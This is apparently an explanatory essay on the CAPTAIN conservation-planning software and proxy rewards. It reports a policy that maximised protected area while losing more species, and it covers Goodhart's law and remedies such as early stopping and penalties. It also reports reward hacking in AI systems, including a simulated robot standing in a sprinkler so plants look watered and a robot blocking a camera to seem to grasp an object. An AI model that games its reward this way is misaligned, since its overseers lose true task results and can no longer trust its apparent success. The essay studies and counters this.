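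Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the software. The 2022 paper declared no competing interests, but three of its four authors, Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli, list Captain Technologies as an affiliation in their later preprint on human feedback. Silvestro also co-authored the New Zealand and German studies. Every published result in which CAPTAIN outperforms Marxan comes from the team that built CAPTAIN, chose Marxan's settings and wrote the simulator. This does not make the results wrong, and others can check them using the published code. Canada would be a good place for an independent test, because the study there used a fixed map of roughly 94,000 cells, fewer than prioritizr has already handled.

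## What happened when protected area was the reward

For the comparisons with Marxan, Silvestro and colleagues trained CAPTAIN to prevent extinctions. In the same 2022 study, they also trained one policy to protect as many cells as possible and another to preserve species with high commercial value, such as timber trees. The simulator, budget and monitoring scheme (a full survey of every species at every step) stayed the same. The researchers ran each policy on 250 simulated landscapes and compared it with the random policy from the monitoring experiment.

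The area policy's reward was the number of protected cells. Protecting a cell with forty species added as much reward as protecting one with none, so the surveys were of no use to the policy. CAPTAIN selects different features for different rewards, so the networks may not have received identical inputs.

### The results

The area policy learned its task well, protecting 27.6% more cells than the random policy by buying the cheapest ones. But it also lost 13.6% more species on average and preserved less commercial value and evolutionary history than the random policy. The table converts the average results into numbers of species for a landscape where the random policy loses 100.

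| Policy trained to | Average species losses compared with random | Species lost if random loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise species loss | 26% fewer | 74 |
| Preserve commercial value | 10.9% fewer | 89 |
| Maximise protected area | 13.6% more | 114 |

Silvestro and colleagues report that species losses under the area and value policies did not differ significantly from those under the random policy, though in the same part of the paper they call the area policy "considerably worse" than random. They describe the area and value policies as reliable at achieving their own objectives but highly inconsistent at preventing extinctions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that maximising area is worse than choosing land at random.

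The main text does not name the statistical test. If the test compared average losses landscape by landscape, a difference of 13.6% over 250 landscapes would miss the usual 5% threshold only if the differences had a standard deviation of at least about 110 percentage points. That could happen if the random policy lost very few species in some landscapes, because a few more extinctions would double the total there. More probably, the researchers mean that the results for individual landscapes ranged widely on both sides of zero. If so, the 13.6% may be a real average, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen in any one region.

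The comparison with the species-loss policy is better supported. That policy lost fewer species than random in almost every landscape, whereas the area and value policies did not reliably beat random. The main text reports no direct test between the trained policies, but the area policy's average losses were about 54% higher than the species-loss policy's. The value policy's were about 20% higher, so the evidence against it is weaker.

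The value policy probably did better than the area policy because its reward still depended on keeping valuable species alive. The land it bought for them also protected other species living there. But raising the survival chance of a tree worth 20 by five percentage points adds as much reward as saving a shrub worth 1 from certain extinction. The value policy also protected less land than the species-loss policy.

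### A nine-site example

Suppose a planner has a budget of 7 and can choose among nine sites of equal size. Six cost 1 each and have the same two species. The other three cost 2 each, and each has one species found nowhere else in the region.

A planner who buys the cheapest sites first gets six sites with two species between them, and the remaining budget of 1 is not enough for a seventh. A planner who wants the most species buys one cheap site and all three expensive ones. Together, these four sites use up the budget and contain all five species.

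The largest possible area is six sites, but the planner could also reach it by buying five cheap sites and one expensive one, for a total of 7. That plan would protect three species instead of two. Both plans earn the same area reward, so training does not favour the better one.

A random planner who keeps buying any site it can afford does better than the one who buys the cheapest first:

| Method | Sites bought | Species protected |
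|---|---|---|
| Cheapest sites first | 6 | 2 |
| Random choice (average) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Most species | 4 | 5 |

The random planner ends up with only two species about once in 84 attempts, when it picks all six cheap sites. It usually buys at least one expensive site, whereas the planner that chooses by price avoids them. On average, the CAPTAIN experiment showed the same pattern, with more land protected than under random selection but fewer species. But the example produces this pattern by assuming that cheap sites duplicate one another's species, and it may have arisen differently in the simulated landscapes.

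### Why the extra land saved so little

Even if the area policy and the random policy had equal true losses, the area policy needed over a quarter more land. If cheap units had been as useful as average ones, the extra land should have prevented more extinctions. The cheap units were therefore probably less useful, partly because of how the simulator set their prices.

CAPTAIN's users can give every cell the same cost or make the cost depend on the current level of disturbance. Costs must have varied between cells in this experiment, because the area policy gained land by choosing the cheapest ones. Silvestro and colleagues say that their framework models the cost of protection as proportional to disturbance, so they probably used that setting here, although the main text does not confirm it for these runs. The published scripts would show which setting they used.

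With that setting, the cheapest units are the ones that people disturb least, and protecting them may change little. The simpler population equation from the restoration version illustrates this. Suppose each of four units has its own tree species, and every species has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a growth rate of 1.2. Three units have a disturbance of 0.2 and cost 2 each, and the fourth has a disturbance of 0.6 and costs 6. The planner has 6 to spend.

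In the quiet units, the trees increase by 8% per step without protection, up to the limit the land can support. In the disturbed unit, they decline by 16% per step. The area policy buys the three quiet units, and the fourth species dies out. Buying only the disturbed unit saves all four species with a third as much land.

This explanation depends on how quickly disturbance spreads. If disturbance rises to 0.4 in the quiet units, trees there begin to decline by 4% per step. In a long enough simulation, buying the three quiet units would then save three species, while buying the disturbed one would save only one. Disturbance increased over time in the 2022 simulations, so early purchases of quiet land may have prevented some later extinctions. The main text does not report how disturbed the area policy's units would have become without protection.

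Another possible cause is that the area policy protected many of the same species more than once. Seeds and young animals spread to neighbouring cells, which also have similar climates, so units close together tend to share species. If the quiet units lay in one remote part of a landscape, the area policy would have protected several units with similar species, whereas randomly chosen units would have been more scattered. The main text does not report how many different species the area policy's units contained in total, so this explanation is an inference.

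The cheap units could also have had fewer species at risk. This seems less likely if prices rose with disturbance, because disturbance kills sensitive species, and the cheaper, less disturbed units would have kept more of their original species. On real maps, prices often reflect the value of farmland, so the relationship between price and species can be quite different.

Researchers could separate these explanations by shuffling the prices among the units of each landscape and training the area policy again. A unit's price would then be unrelated to how disturbed it was, how much it resembled other units or how many species it held. If the area policy then saved more species than choosing units at random, its original failure must have come from the link between price and ecology. To find which part of that link mattered most, researchers could count the species in the units the policy chose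 and run each landscape without protection to see which of those species would have survived anyway.

Silvestro and colleagues argue that aiming for quantity could add to political pressure for residual reserves, which are protected areas in places that nobody wanted to farm, log or fish. The experiment didn't measure this, but their interpretation is consistent with the simulator, where the least disturbed land is the cheapest.

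### Cheap land and threatened species on a real map

The CAPTAIN experiment used invented species. In *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* (2014), Venter, Fuller and colleagues tested a similar choice with range maps for 4,118 threatened birds, mammals and amphibians. They used Marxan to plan an expansion of the world's protected areas, starting from the 12.9% of land outside Antarctica that countries already protected. Each cell's cost was mainly the farming income that would be lost by protecting it.

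The researchers counted a species as adequately covered if enough of its range lay inside protected areas. A species with a range smaller than 1,000 square kilometres needed all of it protected, and one with more than 250,000 needed 10%. The requirement fell gradually between these sizes, and a range of about 16,000 square kilometres needed 55%.

In every plan, each country had to meet its national area target, which was 17% unless the country had proposed another figure. The researchers then varied what else the plan had to achieve:

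| Plan | Total area protected (million km²) | Annual cost in lost farming income | Species adequately covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing protected areas | 17.0 | – | 603 |
| National targets at lowest cost | 25.8 | $4.9 billion | 852 |
| National targets, plus 17% of every ecoregion | 28.7 | $24.8 billion | 867 |
| National targets, with some preference for threatened species | 27.4 | $7.4 billion | 1,848 |
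| National targets, plus adequate coverage of every threatened species | 28.6 | $42.5 billion | 4,118 |

An ecoregion is a large area with a distinctive set of species and habitats, and the researchers' map divided the land into 821 of them. The ecoregion plan and the full species plan protect almost the same amount of land, but the full species plan covers nearly five times as many species. Area alone is therefore a very poor measure of how well a network covers threatened species. The full species plan also costs much more, so the comparison does not show that a government could cover every species with the same money by choosing land more carefully.

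Coverage was low here because, as Venter and colleagues found, cheap land seldom overlaps with the ranges of threatened species. The cheapest land is remote and often dry, while many threatened species live in tropical forests such as those of the Andes and eastern Madagascar. In this case, cheap sites do have fewer threatened species, which was the least likely of the explanations for CAPTAIN's result.

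Range maps often include places where a species does not live. When the researchers simulated this error by deleting parts of the ranges, the number of species that met their targets fell by an average of 5%, but the relationship between cost and coverage stayed much the same.

The study measured species coverage rather than survival and did not include a random plan, so it cannot show whether the cheapest plan would prevent fewer extinctions than a random one. It does show that the conflict between cheap area and species coverage exists outside CAPTAIN's simulator.

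### What would change the result

If all land had the same price, the area reward would no longer favour poor sites, but it would not favour good ones either. Suppose every site in the nine-site example costs 1 and the budget is still 7. Any seven sites then earn the maximum reward, and choosing seven at random protects 4.3 species on average. An area policy in CAPTAIN would likewise do about as well as the random policy, since any way of spending the whole budget would protect the same number of cells.

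Planners still have reason to use prices. *Tradeoffs in the value of biodiversity feature and cost data* found that including the cost of land made plans more efficient in almost all cases. Those plans used prices to meet targets for species, as the nine-site planner does when it finds four sites that together hold all five species and cost exactly 7 in total. Prices cause problems when they are the only difference between sites that affects the reward.

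A larger budget also narrows the gap, because the planner eventually runs out of cheap land. In the nine-site example, a planner that maximises area buys eight sites with a budget of 10 and protects four of the five species. With 12, it buys all nine sites and protects all five species, but it spends 71% more than the 7 the species planner needed.

On the real map, protecting more land closes the gap slowly. Venter and colleagues raised the national targets in steps to 30% of each country, still choosing the land with the lowest farming value. Costs rose steeply, and the additional land did not cover threatened species cost-effectively. The CAPTAIN results are for one budget, so they do not show how much money an area policy would need to match the species-loss policy.

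Requiring the planner to represent every habitat helps only if the habitats are defined finely enough. Suppose the six cheap sites are dry hillside and the three expensive ones are river valley, and the plan must include both habitats. The planner can maximise area with five hillside sites and one valley site, and this plan protects three species. If a more detailed map shows that the three valley sites are marsh, wet meadow and riverside forest, the planner must buy all three. That leaves money for only one hillside site, but the plan protects all five species.

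Real ecoregions are closer to the coarse map. Protecting 17% of each raised the number of adequately covered species only from 852 to 867, and made the plan cost about five times as much in lost farming income. Most of the species that met their targets had very large ranges, because a species spread over several ecoregions gains from protection in any of them. A frog that lives in one valley gains nothing if the planner meets the target elsewhere in the same ecoregion. *Making parks make a difference* explains that conditions vary within biomes and ecoregions, and that costs and threats usually vary with them. A planner can therefore meet an ecoregion's target by protecting only its cheapest land.

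When Venter and colleagues gave species targets some weight in the objective, their plan covered 1,245 more species than existing reserves. That was five times the gain from the cheapest plan, for only 50% more in lost farming income each year. A modest preference for threatened species avoided much of the damage because some of the land those species needed cost only slightly more than the cheapest alternative.

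Fixing the area in advance does not solve the problem if the planner then minimises cost. In the 2026 restoration version of CAPTAIN, Silvestro and colleagues set the number of cells beforehand and made cost a separate part of the reward. The policy can no longer increase its reward by restoring extra cells, but the cost term still gives it a higher reward for choosing cheap ones. If the nine-site planner must buy exactly four sites as cheaply as possible, it buys four of the identical ones at a total cost of 4 and protects two species.

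Governments with a fixed percentage to protect face the same incentive. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure* that the easiest way to protect 30% of a country would be to choose the cheapest areas. They raise a similar concern about companies' reports on their effects on nature, which often depend on simplistic metrics that can lead to significantly smaller benefits than more comprehensive ones. In their simulations, restoration plans made with CAPTAIN improved the predicted results across a wide range of biodiversity metrics.

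## Why optimising a proxy can defeat the goal

Large reserves usually contain more species than small ones, so protected area looks like a sensible proxy. Ecologists describe the pattern with the species-area relation:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species, A is the area, c reflects how rich the land is, and z sets how quickly the number of species rises with area. With z = 0.25, a commonly used value, doubling the area gives about 19% more species.

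CAPTAIN's area policy protected 27.6% more cells than the random policy. On typical land, where the number of species scales roughly with area to the power 0.25, that much extra area would hold about 6% more species (1.276^0.25 ≈ 1.06). Yet on average, the area policy lost more species than the random policy.

The species-area relation describes typical land, but a planner that maximises area buys the cheapest land. If c is 10% lower there, the larger network holds about 4% fewer species than the smaller one (1.063 × 0.9 = 0.957). Because z is small, even doubling the network brings no benefit if the land has 16% fewer species for its size. The relation also predicts the number of species inside reserves, whereas the experiment measured extinctions. Protecting land that nobody threatens adds species to the reserves without reducing extinctions.

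### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The idea is now usually stated more simply as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Barnes, Glew and colleagues apply this to conservation in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*. They argue that effort shifts to increasing the total area protected and loses its connection with biodiversity.

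Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the sites in a region have 50 species on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a quick survey has an error with the same standard deviation. Half the variation in survey counts is then error. If the true counts and the errors both follow a bell curve, a site with a survey count of 80 has an expected true count of only 65, because half of the extra 30 is probably error. The site is still better than average, but a planner who buys it will usually find fewer species than the survey counted.

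*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in AI, suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, because statistics can correct for the expected error. The correction can change which site to buy. Suppose a more careful survey, with an error of only 5, counts 72 species at another site. Only a fifth of the variation in such surveys is error, so the expected true count is 50 + 0.8 × 22 = 67.6, which makes this site the better purchase despite its lower score.

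The distribution of a proxy's errors matters as well as their size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that errors that follow a bell curve do little harm, but rare, enormous errors can reverse the relationship between the proxy and the goal among the highest scores. For this to happen, extreme values must be more common in the error than in the goal. Suppose a database records museum specimens of unknown origin at the museum's address. The species counts could be accurate for almost every cell on the map, yet the cell with the highest count would be the city block where the museum stands.

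Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. According to *Embedded Agency*, typical choices avoid this problem, which starts when a program optimises too hard. A planner who buys the ten cheapest of 100 units gets the cheapest tenth of the land. On a map of 10,000 units, the ten cheapest are the cheapest thousandth, which may be bare rock or ice. A larger map has more good sites, but it also lets a planner with a poor proxy find stranger ones.

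In causal Goodhart, people act on a correlation that does not reflect cause and effect. Remote land has few hunters, so its wildlife survives. The land is also cheap, so governments turn it into reserves. Reserves would therefore contain more wildlife than other land even if they had no effect. If the government then declares a reserve beside a town but hires no rangers, hunting continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a similar problem in language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring program may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

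Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, warns that using the Red List Index as an indicator could affect which conservation actions people choose and how assessors classify species. The index tracks changes in extinction risk, so a government could improve its figures by pressing assessors to move a species into a safer category. Incentives can also create the problem they were meant to solve. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A scheme that pays farmers to restore cleared land could encourage them to clear forest first.

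CAPTAIN's area experiment fits the extremal variant best, because the policy bought unusual land. The other variants fit less well, because the simulator counted protected cells without error, protection always took effect, and no landowner tried to deceive the planner.

### Leaving out something valuable

Area is also an incomplete proxy, because a reserve needs management as well as land. Suppose a conservation agency divides a budget of 100 between the two, and the benefit to wildlife is √(land spending × management spending). The benefit is then zero unless the agency spends on both. If the agency's reward is the amount it spends on land, it maximises that reward by spending the whole budget on land, which leaves nothing for management and produces no benefit to wildlife.

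| Spending on land (the reward) | Spending on management | Benefit to wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Shifting money to land helps at first, because the agency starts with too little land. After the halfway point, each shift does harm, although the reward keeps rising. Barnes and colleagues call a real version of this problem resource dilution, in which protected areas expand but budgets and staff do not.

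*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and a program maximises a proxy that omits at least one of them. If the program settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the program could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its reward.

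They also show when this must leave people worse off than any level they care to name:

- All the attributes compete for a shared resource, so lowering one always makes room to raise another.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is usually because each further gain in an attribute is worth less or costs more than the last.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to cause that much harm.
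- The proxy never changes, and the program keeps optimising it.

These conditions do not always hold in conservation. In the budget example the benefit cannot fall below zero, so the damage has a limit. Competition can also be weaker than the theorem requires. If a rare orchid grows only in a forest that the planner buys for its timber trees, the planner cannot get more timber trees by giving up the orchid.

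### Why the goal rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why a proxy often helps at first. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction through this solid, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction.

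If the angle between the proxy and the goal is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid improves both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can go no further in a straight line. It can still raise the proxy by sliding along the face, but this may make it worse at the goal. Each new face changes the direction again, so performance on the goal may decline there too.

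In reserve planning, the budget is one of these limits. In the earlier nine-site example, the planner has 7 to spend on cheap sites, which all share the same two species, and expensive ones with one unique species each. One path to the largest area runs as follows:

| Step | Cheap sites | Expensive sites | Cost | Total sites (the reward) | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a cheap site | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
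| Buy an expensive site | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Buy an expensive site | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Buy an expensive site | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap one expensive site for two cheap ones | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Swap one expensive site for two cheap ones | 5 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

While money remains, every purchase adds both area and species. Once the budget is spent, the planner can gain area only by swapping out expensive sites, and each swap loses a species.

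Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such declines occur in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They generated random pairs of true rewards and proxies, then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The decline was less severe for programs that gave little weight to future rewards, which is a concern for conservation planners, who need to look decades ahead. But planners do not choose their proxies at random, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real conservation proxies fail.

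### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the strictest standard for a safe proxy. A proxy is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)  and  J_goal(π) > J_goal(π′),

where J is the expected return. In other words, the proxy favours one policy and the goal favours the other. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it can never make the goal worse.

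Their example of a robot cleaning three rooms can be applied to three sites of equal size. Suppose the sites have 10, 15 and 20 species, with none in common, and the proxy is the number of sites protected. This proxy is unhackable as long as the planner chooses definite sets of sites, because any two sites together have at least 25 species, more than any single site. If the richest site had 30 species, the proxy would be hackable, because it would rank the two poorer sites, with 25 species between them, above the richest one.

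The standard becomes much harder to meet as the number of sites grows. Suppose there are 101 sites, again with no species in common, and 50 of them are richer than the other 51. Protecting the 51 poor sites scores higher on the proxy than protecting the 50 rich ones. That ranking is wrong unless each rich site has at most 2% more species than each poor one, and few real landscapes are so uniform.

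Policies that choose at random make the standard almost impossible to meet. With the original three sites, one policy might always protect the site with 20 species, while another might protect both of the other sites 55% of the time and nothing otherwise. The second policy scores higher on the proxy because it protects an average of 1.1 sites instead of 1, but it protects only 13.75 species instead of 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the goal does, unless either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score.

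Under this deliberately strict definition, a single bad pair among billions of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead to the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict and suggest studying when hackable proxies are safe in practice. Calling a proxy hackable therefore means that optimising it could do harm, but does not measure how likely or serious that harm would be.

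### Bad objectives and bad measurements

CAPTAIN's area policy did what its designers asked, so the problem was their choice of objective. A program can also score highly because of a measurement error, without achieving even the narrow objective its designers meant to set.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies the second kind of failure using a simulated robot that waters tomatoes. The true reward depends on how many plants are watered, but the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. A robot trained on the proxy alone earned a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the ordinary baseline policy. Skalse and colleagues cite a similar case of a robot that placed itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object.

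A conservation-planning program could exploit errors in a satellite map in the same way. Suppose the map labels some oil-palm plantations as natural forest, and the program is rewarded for the area of reserves labelled as natural forest. If plantations are cheaper than forest, the program will learn to favour them. It can learn this by trial and error, without understanding the mistake or intending to deceive anyone.

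Better measurement would fix this problem but not the one in the area experiment. With a corrected map, the planner would stop buying plantations. A more accurate measurement of protected area would only help the area policy find the cheapest way to protect more cells.

### Stopping early

Since the goal often rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop training in time. Karwowski and colleagues calculate when to stop from an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when

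(gain in the proxy) ÷ (change in the policy) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain).

If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once the proxy rises at less than half its steepest possible rate. Training beyond that point would begin to reduce performance on at least one goal consistent with the limit. The calculation assumes that each successive change to the policy brings a smaller gain than the last, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to be roughly true of most training methods.

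In their experiments, this rule prevented every decline. But it also stopped many runs in which further training would have helped, and the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. Someone also has to supply θ, and if the true angle is larger than this limit, the rule may offer no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge a sample of outcomes, but for conservation those outcomes may be decades away.

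Stopping training early also cannot add information that is missing from the reward. CAPTAIN's area policy had no reward for saving species, so stopping its training sooner would probably only have made it more like the random policy.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the goal in the situations that arise under a policy people already trust, such as the decisions of experienced planners. Optimising the proxy can lead to other situations, where the correlation no longer holds. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. A program trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so cars on the motorway moved freely while others waited indefinitely.

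Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward as the new policy moves away from the trusted one. They prove that

gain in the goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and goal. The quantity χ² ("chi-squared") measures how differently the two policies behave, and is 0 if they behave identically.

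Suppose the trusted policy chooses evenly among 100 sites, the proxy scores follow a bell curve, and r is 0.8. If a new policy chooses evenly among the 50 highest-scoring sites, each of those sites is twice as likely to be chosen as before, so χ² is 2 − 1 = 1. The average proxy score rises by about 0.8 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain in the goal is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or 0.25 standard deviations.

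If the policy instead chooses among only the ten highest-scoring sites, χ² is 9 and the penalty is 1.8. The proxy score rises by about 1.75, which is less than the penalty, so the goal is not guaranteed to improve. It may still improve, and by a large amount if the errors in the proxy are well behaved, but these sites are so far from typical that a correlation of 0.8 no longer rules out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalty in simulations of traffic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and a pandemic. All the true rewards in the table are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

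| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. For traffic and insulin, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but for the pandemic only 11%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A planner who could measure the true reward well enough to choose the penalty strength this way would have less need of a proxy.

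The penalty should compare the resulting landscapes as well as the yearly choices of land. Limiting how much each decision changes was less effective, because small changes can accumulate. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, choosing slightly cheaper land every year could produce a very different reserve network after thirty years.

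Governments have often put reserves on land that nobody else wanted. Past practice would be the obvious trusted policy for conservation, and staying close to it would repeat that mistake. The guarantee also covers only situations that can occur under the trusted policy, so it would not apply to a plan to protect a kind of habitat that planners have never bought, however valuable.

### Constraints, revisions and independent tests

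Planners can also turn part of the goal into a constraint. In the nine-site example, a planner who maximises area but must protect at least four species buys three cheap sites and two expensive ones. This plan protects exactly four species, although the same money could have protected all five. An optimiser will not exceed a constraint if doing so lowers its reward, so the planner has to set the constraint at the level needed.

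With constraints, nobody has to decide how many hectares a species is worth. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints replace the difficulty of designing a reward with that of choosing the right limits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation is safe if the program holds every omitted attribute constant, but acknowledge that this is hard when there are many such attributes and some are unknown. For example, a planner cannot write a constraint to protect a fungus they have never heard of.

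Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. At each review, people choose the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources used. In the budget example, when the agency spends 20 on land and 80 on management, an extra unit of money does four times as much good on land as on management. At 50 each, an extra unit does equal good on either, so the agency should stop shifting money. Their proof requires the program to waste no resources and to change the world slowly enough for people to react. Conservation reviews may come too late to meet the second condition, because extinction is irreversible.

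Feedback can also correct the reward directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does no worse than a reference policy. As with the penalty in *Correlated Proxies*, this guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

Even with these remedies, planners still need to check the result against something the reward did not include. Silvestro and colleagues found a failure in the area experiment because they counted extinctions as well as protected cells. Planners could extend this by training a policy on half the species in a region and counting how many of the other half survive. If the policy has only learned to raise its score, the second half should do noticeably worse than the first.

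Such a test becomes less useful with repeated use. If planners compare a hundred policies and keep the one that does best on the second half of the species, that result partly reflects luck, so they need a third group of species to evaluate that policy. A simulated test also has the same errors as the simulator. For real forest reserves, Barnes and colleagues recommend estimating how much deforestation each reserve prevented, ideally by comparing it with similar unprotected land. This takes years, but it measures an effect that a planner cannot achieve just by buying more land.

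### When a proxy is good enough

Waiting for a perfect measure would also be a mistake. Barnes and colleagues, who want to abandon area targets, acknowledge that area is simple, objective and cheap to measure. A better measure may cost money that could have bought land, or its data may take so long to collect that loggers reach the land before it is protected.

An imperfect proxy can also capture most of the available benefit. Suppose the proxy scores and true values of a region's sites follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and this relationship holds even among the best sites. A planner who buys the top tenth of sites by proxy score then improves on random choice by 80% as much as one with perfect information. Unless better data were very cheap, buying land now would often be a better use of the money.

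Using protected area as the reward does less harm where land prices bear little relation to species and threats. The risk is also lower if there are only a few sensible sites to choose from, or if the species that the reward omits live in the same places as those it includes. Where rewarding area pushes the planner towards land of little conservation value, a small change to the reward may be enough to correct this, as with Venter and colleagues' modest preference for threatened species.

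Planners can check a proxy before relying on it by having the program produce plans, surveying a sample of the land it selects, and comparing that sample with land chosen at random. A correlation between the proxy and the goal across the whole map is not enough, because most sites on the map will never be in the plan. If the selected land is neither richer in species nor more threatened than the random sample, a higher proxy score is not a reason to buy it.

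## Combining species, carbon, cost and local preferences in one reward

CAPTAIN's area policy ignored species because its reward left them out. The obvious remedy is to put them in, along with everything else that matters, and to give each outcome a weight. In the 2026 restoration study, Silvestro and colleagues trained CAPTAIN on a weighted sum of three rewards:

R = w_C R_C + w_X R_X + w_ε R_ε

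- R_C is the carbon reward, based on how much of the carbon lost through human disturbance has returned. Full recovery scores 1.
- R_X is the biodiversity reward, based on the share of each species' population in restored cells, with higher weights for species in more danger.
- R_ε is the budget reward, which is 1 minus the cost of the restored cells divided by a reference budget.

The weights w_C, w_X and w_ε work as exchange rates. If carbon has a weight of 0.4 and biodiversity 0.1, the planner gains by giving up 0.01 of carbon reward whenever this raises the biodiversity reward by more than 0.04.

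### Five sets of weights

The researchers trained five policies, keeping the budget weight at 0.5 and dividing the other half between carbon and biodiversity.

| Policy | Carbon weight | Biodiversity weight | Budget weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly carbon | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Balanced | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mostly biodiversity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Biodiversity only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

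Every policy restored 3,000 cells, about 30% of the land, but in different places. The researchers ran each policy on 100 simulated landscapes with 500 species, of which an average of 273 were threatened at the start.

| Change over 30 time steps | Carbon only | The other four policies | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that moved to a safer category | 30% | 71–76% | All 500 species |
| Fall in the number of threatened species | About 25% | 62–69% | Threatened species at the start |
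| Fall in the number of Critically Endangered species | Almost none | 27–29% | Critically Endangered species at the start |

The carbon-only policy therefore removed about 68 species from the threatened categories, and the others removed 170 to 190.

Silvestro and colleagues also report that the biodiversity-only policy ended the runs with 36% fewer Critically Endangered species and 73% fewer Endangered species than the carbon-only policy. These percentages are not reductions from the starting numbers.

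Average carbon gain was 24% under the carbon-only policy and just over 11% under the biodiversity-only policy. The researchers call this a net gain, which most naturally means an increase over the carbon stored at the start, although the reward measures recovery as a share of the carbon lost. Under either reading, the carbon-only policy gained about 2.2 times as much.

Carbon declined gradually from policy to policy as its weight fell, but most of the benefit to species came with the first 0.1 of biodiversity weight. An example with three cells shows how this can happen. Suppose the first cell has a carbon reward of 1 and a biodiversity reward of 0, the second 0.95 and 0.8, and the third 0.5 and 1. A carbon-only planner takes the first cell. With weights of 0.4 on carbon and 0.1 on biodiversity, the cells score 0.40, 0.46 and 0.30, so the planner takes the second, which has far more species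 than the first and only slightly less carbon. The third cell would add a few more species, but with much less carbon.

The simulator's risk measure also favours early gains. A species moves to a safer category once restored cells cover 10% of its natural range, and the count of improved species does not rise if coverage then grows to 60%. Policies with larger biodiversity weights may therefore have protected species more thoroughly without raising this count. Silvestro and colleagues tested no weight between 0 and 0.1, so a weight below 0.1 might have been enough.

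Simple rules, including one that chose the cells with the largest number of threatened species relative to their cost, did substantially worse than the trained policies. Comparing the policies with an exact solver would be a stronger test.

### Carbon and species in the Atlantic Forest

For the Atlantic Forest, the researchers ran three of the five policies 30 times each, with different random values for the missing data. The ranges in the table come from these runs.

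| Outcome | Carbon only | Balanced | Biodiversity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | 69.3–70 | 54.3–58.8 | 30.1–36.9 |
| Species found in no restored cell | 42–55 | 3–16 | 2–8 |
| Species still Endangered or Critically Endangered | 15–38 | 0–4 | 0–1 |

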